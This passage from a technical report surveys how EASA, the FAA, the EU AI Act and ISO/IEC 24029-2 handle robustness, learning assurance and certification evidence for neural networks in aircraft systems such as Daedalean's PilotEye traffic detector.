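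EASA's definition of learning assurance requires PilotEye to be sufficiently robust, but there is no algorithm for working out how much its answer should change when the image changes. A limit on pixel changes is especially hard to set because the network has to recognise objects only a few pixels wide. If a glider is 8 brightness levels darker than the sky, changing each pixel by 4 levels can brighten the glider and darken the sky until they match, and the correct answer then changes from "aircraft" to "no object". The maximum change per pixel would therefore have to be less than half the contrast of the faintest aircraft the system must detect.

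Each tile also contains 786,432 colour values, so a proof that lets all of them vary would be far harder than most in the verification contest. The practical alternative is to test under realistic conditions. AOPA gives no detection rates, but it reports that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens and performs worse as visibility falls.

### Why regulators started with low-criticality functions

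Both regulators began with functions whose failure would have limited consequences. The FAA wants to refine its methods on real projects before applying them where a mistake could be catastrophic. EASA has excluded levels A and B for now because there is little operating experience with neural networks and no accepted way to assure them at those levels. Alarie supports this approach and compares it with the introduction of fly-by-wire controls, when aircraft kept mechanical backups until regulators and pilots trusted the new system.

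The comparison is imperfect because fly-by-wire software had written requirements from the beginning, so engineers could check it against them while they gained experience with it. Years of flying with a traffic detector will not produce a definition of which pixel patterns count as an aircraft.

Starting at low assurance levels also avoids the strictest coverage requirements, so approval there would leave open what could replace MC/DC for a flight-control function. PilotEye is the more informative test of the two because, unlike the cruise-level adviser, it faces the problem of the missing specification.

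Daedalean says in *Behind the Scenes* that moving from level C to level A adds verification steps but leaves the implementation steps unchanged. That may be true, but nobody yet knows how to do the verification. Cima and colleagues give the same operating limits for a detector that advises a pilot and for one that feeds a fully autonomous flight computer. The recognition task is the same, but the acceptable failure rate is much lower without a pilot looking out of the window.

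The early projects are still useful, because some problems arise at every level. For example, developers train a network on one kind of computer and run it on another, often after compressing it to run faster. Cima and colleagues require evidence that the network still performs as measured after the transfer. Methods for showing this, and for keeping test data independent, would also apply to more critical functions.

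Service experience would add less. By the 3/*n* rule, even 300,000 flight hours without a failure would only support a claim that the failure rate is at most one per 100,000 hours, and only if someone would have noticed any failure that occurred. Pilots may never learn of an aircraft that both they and the detector missed.

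## What the rules and standards require

Daedalean and Collins had to work out with a regulator what evidence to provide because no finished rule specified it. The most detailed text so far is a non-binding concept paper from EASA, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA applies it one project at a time, basing the special conditions for each product on the paper's objectives.

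The levels in the title describe how much authority the system has. At Level 1, a person makes the decisions and carries them out with the system's help. At Level 2, the system can also choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees and can override it. Level 3 systems act on their own authority, and Issue 02 does not cover them. This scale is separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the consequences of a failure.

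### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's central concept is learning assurance, the planned evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a training process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". The process for aircraft and system requirements is unchanged, and the new methods apply only to the parts of the design that come from training.

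Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance turns this into a W. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) names the steps, and Issue 02 fills them in:

1. Write the requirements for the learned component, including its operational design domain and the quality of its data.
2. Collect and label the data, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
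3. Choose the type of network, the training method and the performance targets.
4. Train the network, using the validation data to compare versions.
5. Verify the trained network on the test data.
6. Convert the frozen network into software or hardware for the aircraft.
7. Verify the converted network, which EASA calls the inference model.
8. Check that the data were suitable and that the verification was complete.
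9. Verify the requirements from step 1 on the finished component.

Step 5 is the middle peak of the W. If the network fails there and the developers then change the data or training, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

This process does not make a network's weights traceable to requirements. EASA accepts that the requirements developers write during training "may not be always traceable" to higher-level ones. It treats them as derived requirements, a category that conventional aviation standards already use for requirements without a higher-level source. Developers must justify each one and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

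EASA acknowledges that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images", so a list of operating conditions cannot show that the data are representative. One method it suggests is a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended conditions. Developers test this program on suitable data, which should score high, and on unsuitable data, which should score low. But someone has to choose the unsuitable examples, and the program may give a high score to a kind of unsuitable data that nobody thought of.

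### Who may apply

EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in components below assurance levels A and B. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to level D, partly because the methods for bounding its errors on new inputs are less mature. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in service. Applicants cannot claim a lower assurance level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system.

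These limits make the missing evidence less dangerous, but they do not supply it. EASA says it will revisit them as experience grows.

### Stability, robustness and generalisation

Issue 02 numbers its objectives. The table lists those that bear most directly on robustness, with examples of evidence based on EASA's suggestions.

| Objective | Requirement | Evidence that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
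| LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness | A plan giving the expected sensor noise and the largest acceptable change in output |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | Give "quantifiable generalisation bounds", then check them on test data | A bound calculated from a large independent test set |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | A comparison of networks trained from different random starts or slightly different data |
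| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole operational design domain | Tests with sensor noise on normal inputs and on inputs at the limits |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model "in adverse conditions" | Tests with snow or fog, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification is complete | Performance results for every pair of operating parameters |
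| IMP-06 | Show that conversion for the aircraft has not harmed the model's properties | A comparison of the trained and converted models |

EASA's terms differ from those of most verification research. Researchers' "local robustness" is closest to "stability" in LM-12, which concerns ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise. EASA uses "robustness" mainly for performance in difficult conditions, although LM-13 also includes adversarial inputs. A proof that an image keeps its label when each pixel changes slightly would therefore help with LM-12 but provide little evidence about performance in fog.

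Le and Cao found that networks trained from different random seeds differ in robustness. EASA's LM-11 would require an applicant to examine such differences, but EASA sets no limit on how large they can be.

The applicant also chooses the perturbation range under LM-02. EASA requires only that "the level of the perturbation should be representative of the ODD" (operational design domain). For a vibration sensor, an applicant could meet this condition by using the sensor's measured error, but for a camera, the condition does not specify what range represents glare or a dirty lens.

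LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain, so local proofs around recorded inputs could not satisfy it on their own.

The completeness check in LM-16 is less demanding for performance than for stability. Suppose a detector has ten operating parameters, such as height and time of day, each divided into five ranges. The tests have to cover the 25 combinations of ranges for each of the 45 pairs of parameters, or 1,125 combinations in total. There are about 9.8 million combinations of all ten parameters. Testing pairs would show whether the detector works in low sun over snow, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, snow and a steep bank are combined.

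For LM-04, EASA gives a bound based on the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible a family of models is:

gap between training error and true error < √((*d* ln(2*m*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*)

Here *m* is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If *d* is 13,000, roughly the number of weights in one ACAS Xu network, the bound on the gap is about 26 percentage points with a million examples and a δ of 1%. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without "an unreasonable amount of training data", so it also accepts bounds based on the test set.

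### Where EASA names formal methods

For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods "promising" but notes that they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". Its example uses a solver to search for inputs that fool the network, not to prove anything about it. The developers add these inputs to the training data. Retraining may improve the network but also changes it, so the developers have to search again.

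EASA's wording is stronger for IMP-06, where it expects specific verification methods, such as formal methods, to be "necessary". The natural property to verify is that the converted network's output stays within a set tolerance of the trained network's for every input in the operational design domain.

This completely specifies the conversion, because the trained network's output counts as the right answer for every input. It works equally well for a network that recognises aircraft, since comparing the two versions doesn't require a definition of an aircraft.

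Current tools may not be able to produce such a proof, since every verifier timed out when Alberti and colleagues tried to compare two small networks. In Issue 02, EASA also mentions running both versions on the same test data to show that the properties still hold. An applicant with a large vision network will probably have to rely on such tests.

EASA expected its research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to refine several of these methods, including those for generalisation and robustness. EASA's joint project with Collins on the bearing estimator had already linked local proofs to the stability objectives.

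### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. It consists of detailed specifications and means of compliance, which are less binding than a regulation.

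In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told Halldale that the proposal creates a single framework for all parts of aviation. The amount of evidence required depends on the system's authority and its effect on safety. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect this framework to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. Without that connection, an aircraft maker has AI specifications but no aircraft rule that requires them. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027.

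In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA described the evidence it expects for AI assurance, which includes defined requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control. This evidence is meant to show that the system performs its intended function within its declared operating conditions. EASA refers to robustness *testing*, so an applicant could presumably comply without a formal proof.

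EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, where the responsible person may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, the method Boeing used to train its collision-avoidance network, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. EASA's website still lists it as a proposal.

### The joint industry standard

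A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE is writing the standard that could turn these objectives into an agreed procedure. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and its first edition is limited to levels C and D. It grew out of the *Statement of Concerns* that the same organisations issued in 2021.

The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. The FAA's 2024 plan listed the standard without a date, and in February 2026 Werner and colleagues still expected the first edition that year. They note that the standard describes operating conditions in much the same way as EASA does, which should reduce the risk of two incompatible sets of documents. They also note that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods. Until regulators accept a published standard, each applicant has to propose its own methods and persuade the regulator that they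 are adequate.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA expects existing US rules to be adequate for neural networks that stay fixed in service. These rules require equipment to perform its intended function without creating unacceptable hazards. The FAA does not consider the existing software guidance adequate for neural networks. The links between requirements and implementation "are broken" because the learned algorithm takes the place of the low-level requirements.

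The FAA divides the problem into two steps. The first is to treat the trained model as "just a mathematical function" and check whether it behaves as required. The second covers the hardware and software that run the function. Conventional methods still work for this step because engineers can trace the code to the network's definition, even though they cannot trace the network to its purpose.

Under this division, assessment focuses mainly on the finished model. In its work with applicants, the FAA has set out six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements, including sensitivity to input perturbation. The applicant and the FAA then settle the details for each project in an issue paper, as they did for the cruise-level adviser. A sensitivity limit can therefore suit a particular function, but companies outside the project may learn little from it.

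Unlike EASA, the FAA does not exclude levels A and B in its roadmap, but it recommends starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects. In 2024 it estimated that agreed methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years. The roadmap lists formal methods as a subject for research, not a requirement. The FAA planned to complete a study of numerical methods for analysing models by mid-2026. It has also proposed an industry standard for testing some networks purely as black boxes.

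### A level A argument without a level A proof

The FAA is still exploring the Overarching Properties as an alternative means of compliance. The properties are intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that anything beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical function at level A. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report does not represent FAA policy.

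The system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a small neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The example uses simulated runway images of 8 by 16 pixels, the same size as in Sydney Katz's taxiing study. A steering error could be catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assumed the highest assurance level.

They treat a robustness failure as a hazard. The network might give a wrong estimate when its input has a common distortion, such as noise or a tilted image, that was missing from the training data. To prevent this, they require the training data to include "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions.

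That is a requirement on the data, and a network can meet it and still fail, as Cheng and colleagues' motorway networks showed. Paul and colleagues also require verification on separate data, but their example requirement for the network is only that it "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft and the runway. It gives no permitted error, so a tester could not decide whether an estimate that is five degrees off passes. The requirements are examples and not a complete set, but a specification for the network would have to include the permitted error.

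The argument for innocuity is harder still, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that its requirements do not need. Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard, and to prevent or contain each one. If they succeed, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. The logic is sound, but it depends on a complete list, and Paul and colleagues accept that it is hard to prove none were missed.

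To contain errors that training cannot remove, the flight management system must announce a failure when the three networks' estimates all disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check would miss an error that all three networks share. Shared errors are probably most likely at night, when the example network's average squared error was four to six times higher than in the other lighting conditions.

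### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies across industries and is much less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in their operating environment, and developers may use backup systems to achieve this. Article 15 does not specify a perturbation range or mention formal proof.

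Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, as a form of attack. This separates security from robustness, which researchers often measure with the same test. A small change to an image is a security problem if someone makes it deliberately, and a robustness problem if it comes from a faulty sensor. The network responds to the change in the same way in both cases, but the relevant range of changes differs, because an attacker looks for the worst change while a sensor produces a typical one.

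The clearest requirement in Article 15 is that developers state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. A buyer can compare that figure with test results. The article also requires "appropriate" robustness, but nobody can check this until a standard or a regulator defines the term.

Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. An aircraft maker would therefore follow EASA's specifications, which adapt Article 15's requirements to aviation. Road vehicles follow a similar route through their own type-approval laws, which is why the car standards remain the more immediate guide for developers.

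As adopted, the Act applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, which would also amend the aviation law, would move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. For aviation, the timing of EASA's own rules matters more than these dates.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is devoted to using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers four kinds of property, each of which holds over a stated domain of inputs:

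- Stability concerns whether the output stays the same throughout the domain. Keeping one label for every image within a perturbation radius is an example.
- Sensitivity concerns how much the output changes as the inputs change, such as the number of hours by which a remaining-life estimate moves.
- Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most. For a taxiing network, an engineer could check whether the centreline matters more than a marking near the runway's edge.
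- Reachability concerns behaviour over many steps in an environment, as in the search for collisions involving ACAS Xu.

These definitions give applicants and assessors common terms for properties that EASA describes more loosely. They do not specify which property a product needs, how large the domain should be or how much change is acceptable.

EASA's slides on the MLEAP aviation project list Numalis as a partner. This French company specialises in formal methods and also edits an ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness.

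### How the texts compare

| Text | Who sets the perturbation range | Proof or tests | What stands in for a full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02 | The applicant, based on the operating conditions | Tests can suffice for robustness; formal methods expected for checking the conversion | Component requirements, operating conditions and requirements on data |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | The applicant, in agreement with the FAA | Decided for each project | The intended function and requirements on the finished model |
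| Paul and colleagues' argument | Engineers and other stakeholders, from foreseeable conditions | Any evidence that supports the argument | Written requirements and a list of possible failures |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not stated | Not stated | An "appropriate level", with declared accuracy |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | The user of the standard | Formal analysis | A chosen property over a chosen domain |

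None of these texts sets a numerical perturbation range, which is sensible because a range that suits a vibration sensor is meaningless for a camera. But this usually leaves the choice to the company that has to pass the test, and the test is easier to pass with a smaller range. The assessor's most important task may therefore be to challenge the range before looking at any result.

None of the aviation texts makes proof of robustness a general condition of approval. Such a requirement would exclude nearly all large vision networks, however well they perform. Accepting tests keeps those networks eligible but leaves uncertainty about how they behave on untested inputs.

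### Process or product

Regulators and companies disagree about whether approval should depend mainly on how a network was developed or on how the finished network behaves. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "standards first" and the FAA's as "applications first". The two approaches differ in timing as well as evidence, but EASA's objectives cover how a network is developed in much more detail.

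One reason to examine the development process is that some errors are not visible in the product. For example, an assessor who sees only the final network and its score cannot tell whether the developers picked it by comparing many networks on the test images. Records of the data and each training run also help investigators find the cause of a failure. Aviation already relies on examining the development process for conventional software.

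Those who would judge the product reply that a good process does not guarantee a good network. A disciplined process is weaker evidence of a good result when nobody can trace requirements to weights, and Le and Cao's networks differed widely even though they came from the same procedure. Kyle Ford's argument for verifying a function by its behaviour supports this side. The FAA adds that the technology is too varied and too new for a single list of evidence to suit every application.

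In practice the two positions are closer than this suggests. EASA asks applicants to state how much credit they want for their training tools and to qualify the tools accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA prefers to rely on those tools as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. Collins gave the FAA a full account of the training data and procedure before the FAA agreed to the method for the cruise-level adviser.

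The argument for judging the product is strongest where engineers can obtain the right answer for any input, as they can for the cruise-level adviser. For Daedalean's traffic detector, almost all the evidence about the product comes from tests on collected images. The value of that evidence depends on how the images were chosen, labelled and kept from the developers.
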